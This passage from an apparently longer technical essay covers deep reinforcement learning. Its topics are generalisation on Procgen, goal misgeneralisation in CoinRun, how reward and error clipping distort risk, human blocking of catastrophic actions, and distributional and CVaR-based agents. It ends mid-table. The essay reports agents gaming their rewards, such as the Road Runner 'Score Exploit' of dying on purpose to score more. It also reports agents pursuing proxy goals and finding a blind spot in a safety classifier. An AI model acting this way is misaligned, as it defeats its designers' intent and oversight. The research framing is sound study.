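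The older algorithms also learned poorly from varied training. DQN's network design almost completely failed to learn on Procgen, even when trained with PPO. Rainbow learned nothing worthwhile with its default settings. Even with a larger network and changes to its training, it remained less consistent than PPO. Training the original DQN on more levels would therefore probably not have cured its brittleness.

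Researchers still commonly train on 200 levels per game, the number Procgen's developers recommended for its easy setting. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses this protocol to test changes to deep Q-learning. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports a significant improvement from a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of its input. Because 200 levels is far fewer than the number that closed the generalization gap in 2019, the gap that remains in such work is not evidence against variety.

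Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared PPO agents with random play on the same levels. The agents trained on 200 levels for only 8 million steps, a small budget, so their scores don't represent the best current methods. Keshari tested each policy twice, first sampling actions from its probabilities and then always taking the most probable action. The gaps in the last column are for sampled actions.

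| Game | Random play, new levels | Actions drawn, new levels | Most probable action, new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

Miner and Heist have nearly equal gaps between performance on training levels and new ones, but on new levels the Miner agents did about five times as well as chance and the Heist agents no better than chance. CoinRun's gap was almost zero, although the agents completed only about 57% of levels, because they were equally mediocre in training. In Miner, always taking the most probable action instead of sampling made a fairly good policy worse than random play. Keshari suggests that an agent making fixed choices may keep repeating a failing route that random choices would eventually let it escape, much like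 the DQN agent that kept naming the wrong item of clothing, but does not isolate the cause.

Even after longer training, agents did no better than chance on new levels of Heist, a game in which the agent must collect keys to open locks. After 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel, the score rose to 6.94 on training levels but was 3.00 on new ones. A Heist level is worth 10 points if completed and 0 otherwise, so the agents completed about 69% of the training levels and 30% of the new ones. A standard algorithm trained on only 200 levels can therefore still learn those levels without gaining any measurable skill on new ones.

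### The coin that moved

CoinRun's generator varied almost everything except the position of the coin, which was always at the right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. Procgen agents had needed at most a tenth as many levels to generalize well, so the ordinary generalization gap should have been very small. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin.

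The training reward did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", because both earned the same score on every level. Pong has the same ambiguity between the ball and the opponent's paddle. Adding any number of levels would not resolve it if the coin stayed at the right end in all of them.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways to fail after such a change. In a failure of capability, the agent no longer does anything sensible, like the A3C agent stuck in the corner of a new maze. In goal misgeneralisation, it still acts skilfully but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. Because the reward function is correct, goal misgeneralisation is a robustness problem rather than a specification problem in Leike and colleagues' division.

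A low score can't distinguish the two failures, so the researchers proposed a formal test. Let τ be the path that the agent takes. They compare two explanations of it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

The definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the second is that it is mechanically following a rule that links observations to actions. The path has a probability under each explanation, and the weights η are the explanations' prior probabilities. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low but the first explanation is more probable on average.

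The researchers checked this definition on artificial paths in a grid. When the path led straight to the goal's old position, the probability of the goal-seeking explanation was 0.9999. When the path was random until it reached a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation is impractical for a game like CoinRun, where the diagnosis depends on seeing that the agent can still get through the level.

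Even there, "goal" is a loose description. PPO, like A3C, trains both an actor and a critic, and the two learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to them. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place the critic valued most.

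A variant of Heist gives a less trivial example. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent could still find keys, which takes some skill, but it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad states, whereas an incapable one causes only accidents. In CoinRun the only harm is a missed coin. The score may not reveal the problem, because an agent running right often hits the coin by chance. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the trained agent did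 not seek out the coin.

Agents needed little extra variety in training once researchers knew which feature to vary. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents misgeneralised far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for agents to find it anywhere. Variety can therefore help beyond the range of the training examples, provided the relevant feature varies at least somewhat. Some tasks require more variety than this. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, agents trained with the cheese near the top right corner kept heading for that area until the region where it could appear was quite large.

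### Does this count as robustness?

One objection to varied training is that it moves the test inside the training distribution without making agents robust to distributional shift. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) raises this concern. Training on generated levels overcame overfitting to a fixed set of levels, but agents could then overfit "on a higher level", to the generator's distribution. Leike and colleagues had left varied training out of their experiment for a similar reason.

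On a strict definition of distributional shift, the success of varied training doesn't refute the claim that deep reinforcement learning agents usually cope badly with such shifts. The failure when the coin was moved shows that an agent can do well on new levels from the same generator and still fail after a real shift.

But an agent may not need to handle every possible shift. If its users can foresee how conditions will vary and reproduce that variation in training, they only need it to perform well on new examples of that variation. That is still an achievement. CoinRun has about four billion possible levels, so an agent that completes 98% of new ones after training on 16,000 can't be relying on a memorised route for each. Roboticists use the same approach, called domain randomisation, when they train a policy in a randomised simulator before moving it to a real machine.

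Training on more varied games fails as a cure when nobody foresees the relevant change. Training A3C on Breakout with many backgrounds would probably have prevented its collapse when Gamrian and Goldberg drew lines on the screen, but there is little reason to expect that training to help with a raised paddle. CoinRun's designers set out to measure generalisation, yet they always put the coin in the same place. They had no reason to move it, because they had defined the task as collecting a coin at the end of the level.

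Results from games may also overstate how well varied training works elsewhere. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents generalised well in simulated tasks once the training data were diverse enough, but overfitted more when their observations came from natural images. The paper suggests that the simulations contain relatively little noise and few misleading patterns. Camera images of a real street would contain plenty of both, and the agent's designer could not list them all in advance.

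## In what sense do DQN and A3C ignore risk?

DQN and A3C are designed to maximize expected return, whether they train on one game or on thousands of levels. Their learning rules therefore ignore the spread of outcomes. DQN is not exactly risk-neutral, however, because two of its engineering choices distort the average it is supposed to learn.

### Why both agents learn the average

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. One always leads to a position worth 8. The other is a gamble that leads to a position worth 10 with probability 0.9 and one worth −5 with probability 0.1. The gamble's mean value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. For simplicity, the example has no immediate rewards and ignores the discount for this step.

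DQN's basic loss is the squared difference between a target and the network's estimate. Each time the agent gambles, the target Z is either 10 or −5, and the average loss for an estimate q is

average of (Z − q)² = variance of Z + (mean of Z − q)²

Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals the mean. For the gamble, the loss is 20.25 + (8.5 − q)², so the best estimate is 8.5 and DQN prefers the gamble to the sure 8. The spread contributes only the constant 20.25, which no estimate can reduce. A gamble between 15 and −50 with the same probabilities also has a mean of 8.5, so DQN would value it equally under this loss.

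A3C reaches the same preference by another route. If its policy picks the gamble with probability p, the expected return is

J(p) = 8.5p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 0.5p

which rises with p. Mnih and colleagues start from a rule whose updates are an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected return, so on average training makes the gamble more likely. Individual updates can point the other way. At p = 0.5 the critic's correct baseline is 8.25, so winning the gamble has an advantage of 1.75 and losing it has an advantage of −13.25. One loss therefore discourages the gamble more than seven times as strongly as one win encourages it. But wins are nine times as common, and the average advantage is 0.9 × 1.75 − 0.1 × 13.25 = 0.25.

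The entropy bonus doesn't make A3C more careful, because it rewards randomness in the choice of action regardless of how random the outcome is. With a weight of 0.01, it is also far too small to matter here, since the sum of return and bonus is highest when p is so close to 1 that the agent practically always gambles.

This describes the goal of training, which a short run may not reach. An agent that loses its first few gambles may start avoiding them and then rarely get the experience that would correct its estimate of their value. This avoidance can look like caution, but more practice with the gamble would remove it.

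### Error clipping

In practice, DQN clips its errors as well as its rewards, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, so a single outcome can pull on the estimate only so hard. For the gamble, the estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.9 × (10 − q) = 0.1 × 1

The solution is q = 10 − 1/9, or about 9.89. The good outcome is within 1 of this estimate, so its error is not clipped. The bad outcome is almost 15 away, but clipping treats it as if it were 1 away. This moves the estimate from the mean, 8.5, almost to the median, 10. DQN would therefore choose the gamble over a sure 9, although the gamble is worth less on average. If the bad outcome were −5,000 instead of −5, the mean would be −491, but the estimate would still be about 9.89.

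Error clipping makes the network underweight rare outcomes that are far from the usual one, whether they are good or bad, so this behavior is not risk-seeking. For example, an action that leads to a position worth 100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise to one worth 0, has a mean value of 10. With DQN's clipped loss, the network learns a value of about 0.11, so the agent would choose a sure 1 instead.

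The distortion arises only when chance moves the target more than 1 away from the estimate in a single step. If the same bad outcome develops over many steps, every error may stay small enough for the squared loss to apply, and the estimates will be close to the true averages. A3C's policy update has no comparable limit because it uses the full advantage.

### Reward clipping

Reward clipping distorts DQN's choices before the network estimates anything. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 points is worth 100 points on average, ten times as much as a sure 10 points. After clipping, the sure 10 points count as 1 and the gamble is worth 0.1 on average, so DQN takes the 10 points.

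DQN is risk-neutral about the clipped reward, but relative to the actual score it is risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. A sure loss of 10 points counts as −1, while a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 counts as −0.1 on average, so DQN would risk the 1,000-point loss to avoid the 10-point one.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that, in practice, clipping makes the agent maximise how often it is rewarded instead of how much. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this happens to suit the design of many Atari games, which helps explain why DQN scored so well despite training on clipped rewards instead of the games' actual points.

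Van Hasselt and colleagues developed a method called Pop-Art to find out how agents play when they see unclipped rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learning targets and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ or σ changes, Pop-Art also adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions, measured in game points, stay the same. The network can then learn from rewards of any size without the enormous updates that would otherwise disrupt it.

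Double DQN was trained on 57 games for 200 million frames each, with either the usual reward clipping or Pop-Art. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 games, and its median advantage in human-normalised score was only 0.4 percentage points. Scores on individual games changed much more, in both directions. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but clipping gave the agent the same reward for a ghost as for a pellet. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

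In Time Pilot, training on unclipped rewards lowered the score. The Pop-Art agent, which was trained this way, quickly shot a mothership, which brought many points and moved it to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a strategy that was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to discounting, which kept both agents from looking far ahead. The experiment changes reward clipping and error clipping together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

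Replacing clipping doesn't necessarily restore risk neutrality either. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that target compression, which shrinks large values more than small ones, had become the dominant method for handling unclipped Atari rewards. If the compression takes square roots, a sure 81 becomes 9, while an even chance of 0 or 196 averages 7, although its mean before compression is 98. An agent that learns the average of compressed values would choose the sure 81. Compression is meant to stabilise learning, but here it also makes the agent somewhat risk-averse about gains.

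### What death costs

Losing the ball in Breakout takes no points away. For DQN, the target after a lost life is just the last reward, so death costs the agent only the future reward it misses. If the agent would otherwise have earned an average reward of c per decision indefinitely, that cost is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, this is 100c, so an agent that dies loses the equivalent of 100 decisions' worth of undiscounted reward, or about 6.7 seconds of play. Later rewards still count, since the first 100 decisions contribute about 63% of the discounted total. Van Hasselt and colleagues give a looser horizon of "a dozen or so seconds", which covers about 84%.

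An agent in Space Invaders might shoot one alien every two seconds, or every 30 decisions. Death lowers its objective by about 3.3 aliens, even if it would otherwise have survived for another twenty minutes and shot 600. To maximize that objective, the agent should accept nearly a 30% chance of immediate death for one extra alien, because 0.3 × 3.3 is about 1.

Error clipping leads the agent to accept even greater risks. If a step carries a probability p < 1/2 of death, the clipped loss lowers the value estimate by only about p/(1 − p), however much the agent stands to lose. This is always less than 1, so the reward for one extra alien would justify almost a 50% chance of death. These figures assume that the danger is random. If the screen shows whether the agent is about to be hit, the network can learn separate values for the safe and fatal positions.

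Ending each training episode when the agent loses a life makes death worse for the agent. If the episode continued, an agent with lives to spare would lose only the time until it was back in play. It can even gain points by dying in Road Runner, a side-scrolling game in which the player runs from a coyote and collects birdseed. Deep reinforcement learning agents are known to discover that dying at a precise moment lets them repeat part of the first level. They score more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls this the Score Exploit. The agent dies because doing so raises its score, not because it overlooks a danger.

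### Disasters that the agent forgets

So far the agent has known the true probabilities. In a long training run, it may forget about a disaster altogether. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves left or right by 0.01 plus some random noise. The reward at each turn equals the position, so it increases toward the top, but going over the edge ends the episode. A good player simply goes right when low on the hill and left when close to the top.

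DQN learned this quickly but collapsed to always moving right as training continued. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it kept failing at a constant rate. Lipton and colleagues attribute these failures to forgetting. Once the agent avoids a disaster, new experience gradually pushes the old examples out of the replay memory, and nothing stops the network's estimates from drifting until the agent has the accident again. A large negative reward doesn't help once the examples that contain it are gone.

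Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network F to predict the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It has separate stores of dangerous and safe states and draws half its training examples from each, so new experience can't crowd out the dangerous ones. The prediction then reduces the learning target:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′; θ) − λ · F(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes. The researchers also proved a limit on the cost of this penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, the penalty lowers the best achievable average reward by no more than λε. The guarantee is useful when good play keeps well clear of danger, and weak in a game where scoring requires going close to it.

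The Atari results are less clear. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe and found that intrinsic fear raised rewards in Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. It lowered the catastrophe rate in Asteroids but not in Seaquest. Ordinary DQN got no reward in Freeway in the time available, so the improvement there probably came from having an extra learning signal. They also tried replaying catastrophic states more often, but this didn't help, as it should have if the loss of old examples were the whole explanation.

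Saunders and colleagues tested forgetting more directly, though their main aim was to prevent every catastrophe during training. They defined one type of catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. A human watched the early training and blocked any action that was about to cause one.

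For comparison, they trained agents that received a large penalty for a catastrophe but could still cause one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best return the agents achieved in a whole episode, so even a risk-neutral agent should avoid catastrophes. The agents mostly did, but the rate of catastrophes levelled off above zero.

To find out why, the researchers took an A3C agent that had mastered Pong under supervision and counted how often it attempted the forbidden move. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it chose its actions at random or always took the most probable one.

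| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | On | 0.012 |
| Most probable | On | 0.079 |
| Random draw | Off | 0.003 |
| Most probable | Off | 0 |

Switching off learning reduced the attempts in both cases, which strongly suggests that continued training was undoing what the agent had learned. While the agent was still learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts that remained with learning off were due to random choice.

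Forgetting is different from risk neutrality. The penalty already made the forbidden move a very bad choice on average, so the objective did not cause the mistake. Even an agent that gave extra weight to bad outcomes could make the same mistake if its estimates no longer included them.

Blocking worked better than penalties in simple cases. After about four hours of human supervision, a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over, and the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the classifier was itself brittle. After 16 million frames, the agent's search for points led it to discover that it could run to the top right corner and wait there for the coyote, a position the classifier didn't recognise as dangerous.

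The human labour is also hard to scale. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would provide one example in about 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 would take about 110 days. A human must therefore watch a safer agent for longer to learn what its remaining mistakes look like. *UniIntervene++* (2026) says that more recent robot-learning systems still generally require an operator to watch and decide when to step in. It proposes giving that job to a second learning agent, with a human as backup.

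### Is expected return the wrong aim?

One can defend expected return by arguing that the rewards should already express how bad each outcome is. If −5 understates the disaster in the gamble, the designer should lower it. At any value below −10, the gamble's mean drops below 8 and a risk-neutral agent chooses the sure option. This defence rests on a theorem from the 1940s, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function then includes ordinary caution about money or points, so the agent needs no separate aversion to risk.

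Repetition also favours maximising the average. Over 100 independent choices, the gamble has only about a 12% chance of yielding less in total than taking the sure 8 each time, and over 1,000 choices the chance is below one in a thousand. This argument suits Atari because, as Saunders and colleagues remark, the people who run these agents don't care if an agent dies millions of times while mastering a game. The argument is much weaker for a robot that one accident would destroy, since the robot may not survive to collect the later winnings.

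In practice, these agents can't always use a well-chosen reward. DQN's clipping turns a penalty of −50 or −5,000 into −1. Saunders and colleagues met this problem in Space Invaders, where clipping prevented them from setting a penalty larger than the agent's total return. The Pong experiment shows that even an unclipped penalty may lose its effect as training continues.

Very rare disasters are also hard to learn from. Suppose an action has a one-in-10,000 chance of a loss of 100,000. Its average loss is 10, but the standard deviation is about 1,000, so the agent would need around a million tries to estimate the average to within about 1. After 1,000 tries, there is a 90% chance that the agent has never encountered the disaster and estimates the action's average loss as zero. A risk-averse agent with the same experience would have the same problem, because it would also lack evidence of the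 disaster.

Turning a utility function into rewards is also difficult because the value of a point can depend on how many the agent already has. This happens, for example, when the designer wants to avoid very low final scores and cares little about extra points above 1,000. Rewarding the agent with the change in utility at each step solves this, because the changes add up to the utility of the final score minus that of the starting score. But the agent then needs access to its current score, and the changes add up exactly only without discounting, which both DQN and A3C use. Some measures of risk, such as CVaR (the average over a given fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst), can't be written as the expected value of any single fixed utility function.

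The defence is strongest against the original complaint in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The paper treats distributional shift as a robustness problem, where the reward is already right, so by its own standard a higher average return is always better. In its test of distributional shift, the agent must cross lava by a bridge that has moved one cell since training. An agent that knew the bridge might move would stay further from the lava just to raise its average return. DQN and A3C have no reason to do so, because their estimates of return reflect only the layout they trained on. Their problem here may be that they lack uncertainty about the world, for which risk aversion would be at best a substitute.

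## Can an Atari agent be made sensitive to risk?

An agent that stores only the average return of each action can't distinguish a guaranteed return of 8 from a gamble that averages 8. To take risk into account, it needs an estimate of how returns are spread and a way to use that estimate when choosing actions. Distributional reinforcement learning, which is unrelated to distributional shift, provides the estimate by learning the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. The best-known Atari agents of this kind still choose actions by their mean return.

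### Learning a distribution

The method starts from the distributional Bellman equation, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) put at the centre of *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*:

Z(s, a) = R + γ · Z(S′, A′)

Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s. The equals sign means the two sides have the same distribution, and the capital letters on the right stand for the random reward, next state and next action.

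Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads to the gamble from the previous section, worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. With γ at 0.99, the return is 9.9 or −4.95, with the same probabilities. DQN's basic loss would reduce this distribution to its mean, 8.415, a return that never occurs.

C51, the agent that Bellemare and colleagues built on this equation, uses DQN's network design but outputs 51 probabilities for each action, one for each of 51 fixed returns spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. Neither 9.9 nor −4.95 is one of these returns, so C51 splits the probability of each between the two nearest ones, giving more to the closer. The 10% chance of −4.95 becomes 6.25% on −4.8 and 3.75% on −5.2. Returns above 10 count as 10, and returns below −10 count as −10. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the resulting target probabilities.

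In one Space Invaders position, three of the available actions would release the player's laser too early and eventually lose the game. C51 gave these actions a significant probability of a return of 0, while the safe actions had similar distributions to one another. An agent could use this information to avoid danger, but C51 normally takes the action with the highest average return. Bellemare and colleagues left other ways of choosing to future work.

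C51 would therefore still prefer the gamble to a sure 8. It is even closer to risk-neutral than DQN, because its loss does not clip large errors. Rainbow builds on C51 and also chooses actions by their mean return, so the Rainbow agent that Leike and colleagues tested in their gridworlds ignored risk even though it was learning a distribution of returns.

A risk-averse rule would depend on the learned spread of returns, so it matters what that spread represents. The Atari emulator is deterministic, but Bellemare and colleagues list three reasons returns can still look random to the agent: it doesn't see the game's full state, its policy keeps changing during training, and its estimates contain errors. C51 also adds spread when it divides a probability between neighbouring values, which preserves the mean but increases the variance by up to 0.04 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99,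 this could produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 even in a perfectly predictable game. The extra spread doesn't harm an agent that acts on the mean, but a risk-averse agent would treat it as danger.

### From fixed returns to quantiles

Quantile agents fix the probabilities and learn the returns, the reverse of what C51 does. The 10% quantile is the value that separates the lowest 10% of returns from the rest. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) introduced QR-DQN, which learns the values of a fixed set of quantiles for each action, so it needs no preset range of returns.

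Quantile regression learns the quantiles of the return by weighting errors unequally. For the quantile at level τ, a return above the estimate raises it with weight τ, and a return below lowers it with weight 1 − τ. At the 10% level, a low return therefore moves the estimate nine times as far as a high one. These moves balance when nine returns are above the estimate for every one below it, which is the definition of the 10% quantile.

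In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) made the quantile level τ an input to the network, so their agent, IQN, can estimate any quantile. It trains on levels drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table gives human-normalised scores on 57 Atari games with no-op starts.

| Agent | What the network estimates | Mean | Median |
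|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | The average return | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | The probabilities of 51 fixed returns | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | A fixed set of quantiles | 864% | 193% |
| IQN | The quantile at any requested level | 1,019% | 218% |
| Rainbow | The same as C51, with several other improvements to DQN | 1,189% | 230% |

All five agents in this comparison chose actions by expected return, so risk aversion can't explain the gains. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that predicting a distribution gives the network more to learn from and a steadier target. The scores are the best that each agent reached during training, so they overstate how well all five perform.

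### Conditional value at risk

A risk-averse agent needs a number other than the mean by which to rank distributions. Researchers often use conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes as a gold standard in banking regulation. It is the average return over the worst given fraction of outcomes. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formula

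CVaR_τ(Z) = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ F⁻¹(u) du

where F⁻¹(u) is the quantile of Z at level u. For the gamble between 10 and −5, the quantile is −5 up to level 0.1 and 10 above it. The worst 10% of outcomes are all −5, so CVaR at the 10% level is −5. The worst 50% contain all of the −5 outcomes and enough of the 10s to make up the rest:

(0.1 × (−5) + 0.4 × 10) / 0.5 = 7

At the 100% level, the gamble's CVaR is its mean, 8.5. A sure 8 has a CVaR of 8 at every level, so an agent that maximises CVaR takes the sure 8 at levels below 75% and the gamble at levels above 75%.

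IQN needs only a small change to act on CVaR. To estimate an ordinary mean, it averages the quantiles at 32 levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To estimate CVaR at the 10% level, it draws the levels between 0 and 0.1 instead. Dabney and colleagues write the general rule as

Q_β(s, a) = average of Z_β(u)(s, a), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

Here Z_β(u) is the quantile at level β(u), and the function β distorts the distribution by making some levels more likely than others. Setting β(u) = u gives the mean, and β(u) = τu gives CVaR.

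### Caution in six Atari games

Dabney and colleagues tried several such distortions on Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders. The distorted value determined both the agent's moves and the next action in its learning target. One distortion, known as CPW, imitates the way people weigh probabilities in experiments. Another, named after the actuary Shaun Wang, shifts the levels up or down:

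β(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A negative η makes the agent risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. With η at 1.5, the risk-seeking setting in the experiment, a draw of 0.5 becomes 0.93, so the agent judges actions mostly by their better outcomes.

The researchers compared the agents by average score, which should favour the risk-neutral agent. Yet both risk-averse agents did much better than the risk-neutral one in Asterix and Assault. The more cautious one, which maximised CVaR at the 10% level, scored somewhat lower in Q*bert and Space Invaders. The risk-seeking agent did significantly worse than the risk-neutral one in three of the six games, and CPW made almost no difference.

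Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may raise the average score because it works as a rule of thumb for staying alive, and survival often brings more points, but the question remains open. Their suggestion fits the effect of discounting, which makes an agent undervalue survival relative to the published score. Pessimism about dangerous actions may partly correct for this. If so, the agents' caution in Asterix and Assault compensated for a mismatch between the training objective and the score, rather than trading average score for safety.

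The experiment shows that making an Atari agent sensitive to risk changes how it plays. Because the results are averages, they don't show whether the risk-averse agents did better in their worst games, the outcomes CVaR is meant to improve.

### When caution at every step backfires

Choosing the action with the best CVaR at every step does not always produce the best CVaR for the whole episode. Suppose an episode has two steps. First, a coin toss gives the agent 0 or 20 points. Then the agent chooses between a sure 8 and the gamble between 10 and −5. The designer wants to maximize the 50% CVaR of the total undiscounted score.

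At the second step, the gamble has a CVaR of 7, so an agent that applies CVaR at that moment takes the sure 8. Its total is 8 or 28 with equal probability, and the worst half of its episodes average 8. If it had taken the gamble instead, the totals would have been:

| Coin toss | Gamble | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lost | −5 | 0.05 |
| 0 | Won | 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | Lost | 15 | 0.05 |
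| 20 | Won | 30 | 0.45 |

The first two rows are the worst half, and they average 8.5. The cautious agent therefore does worse than a risk-neutral one by the designer's risk-averse standard.

The error comes from ignoring the coin toss. After a bad toss, every possible total is already in the worst half, so only the gamble's average matters. After a good toss, every total is in the better half, so neither choice affects the CVaR. Researchers call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan at the start of the episode is to gamble after a bad toss, but an agent that measures risk afresh at that point no longer follows it.

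One response is to change the objective. Static CVaR measures the risk of the total return, as the designer did in the example. Dynamic CVaR applies the measure at every step to the value it gave the next step. A plan that is best by this standard remains best as the episode unfolds, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that dynamic CVaR compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step. Suppose an agent faces two coin tosses, each worth 0 or 10 points. Static CVaR at the 50% level averages the worst half of the totals and values the pair at 5, whereas dynamic CVaR at the same level counts only the bad side of each toss and values the pair at 0. Over the thousands of decisions in an Atari game, dynamic CVaR could become extremely pessimistic. Static CVaR seems the more natural objective for a game in which only the final score matters.

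The action rule used in IQN maximises neither static nor dynamic CVaR. Given a choice between a sure 3 and the two tosses, it would choose the tosses, because it uses the distribution of the whole remaining return, which has a CVaR of 5. An agent maximising dynamic CVaR would take the 3. In the earlier example, IQN's rule would ignore the first toss and choose the sure 8, which an agent maximising static CVaR would not do. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proved that the usual way of choosing actions can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither kind of CVaR.

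### Remembering the reward so far

Lim and Malik's remedy is to keep track of the reward the agent has already received and use it when choosing an action. It relies on another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR_τ(Z) = max over b of [b − (1/τ) · average of max(b − Z, 0)]

The number b acts as a target score, and max(b − Z, 0) is how far the return Z falls short of it. For a fixed b, maximising CVaR means minimising the average shortfall, which an agent can do one step at a time if it knows its score so far.

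In the coin-toss example, b = 10 is a suitable target. After a bad toss, the sure 8 leaves a shortfall of 2. The gamble leaves a shortfall of 15 one time in ten, or 1.5 on average, so the agent gambles. After a good toss, it has already passed the target, so either choice will do. The formula gives this policy a CVaR of 10 − 1.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 8.5, the same value as before.

Lim and Malik report that their method learned better CVaR policies than the usual method on synthetic and real data. However, their agent uses the running total only to choose its actions, and the network that estimates future returns doesn't receive it. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this a partial version of the remedy. The omission matters because an agent that is behind its target will play differently later, which changes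 the distribution of its future returns.

Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore give the running total, which they call the stock, to the network as an input. The stock starts at c₀ = −b, and after each reward r it changes from c to

c′ = (c + r) / γ

Dividing by γ expresses the total in the units of the current step, because later rewards count for less. A policy based only on the state and the stock can provably come as close as desired to the best CVaR achievable by any policy, including those that remember the entire episode. The agent still has to find a good starting value c₀, which it does by trying a range of values.

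*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* examines an alternative in which the agent adjusts its risk level during the episode instead of tracking its score. In the example, a bad toss would raise the level from 50% to 100%, so the agent would then choose actions by their mean outcome. The paper tries to explain why methods based on this idea have sometimes failed.

To test their approach, Ávila Pires and colleagues added the stock to QR-DQN and trained the new agent, DηN, on a 4-by-4 grid. One exit was worth 1 point and another was worth 3, but the squares next to the better exit took away 2 points half the time. The same trained agent usually took the safe exit at low CVaR levels and the risky one more often as the level rose. The risk was mild, since an unlucky agent that crossed one penalty square still finished with about 1 point. A low CVaR level counts only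 the worst outcomes, so the agent gives up an even chance of 3 points to avoid a slightly worse bad outcome.

DηN also sometimes earned nothing, which is a poor result at any risk level. Errors in its estimates could make every action look equally good, so it moved at random. Meanwhile, repeated division by γ made its negative stock grow until no future reward could offset it.

In their Atari experiment, the agent played Pong and had to reach a chosen discounted return, positive or negative, by winning and conceding the right number of points. The experiment did not test risk aversion. The table gives averages over 12 training runs.

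| Target | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
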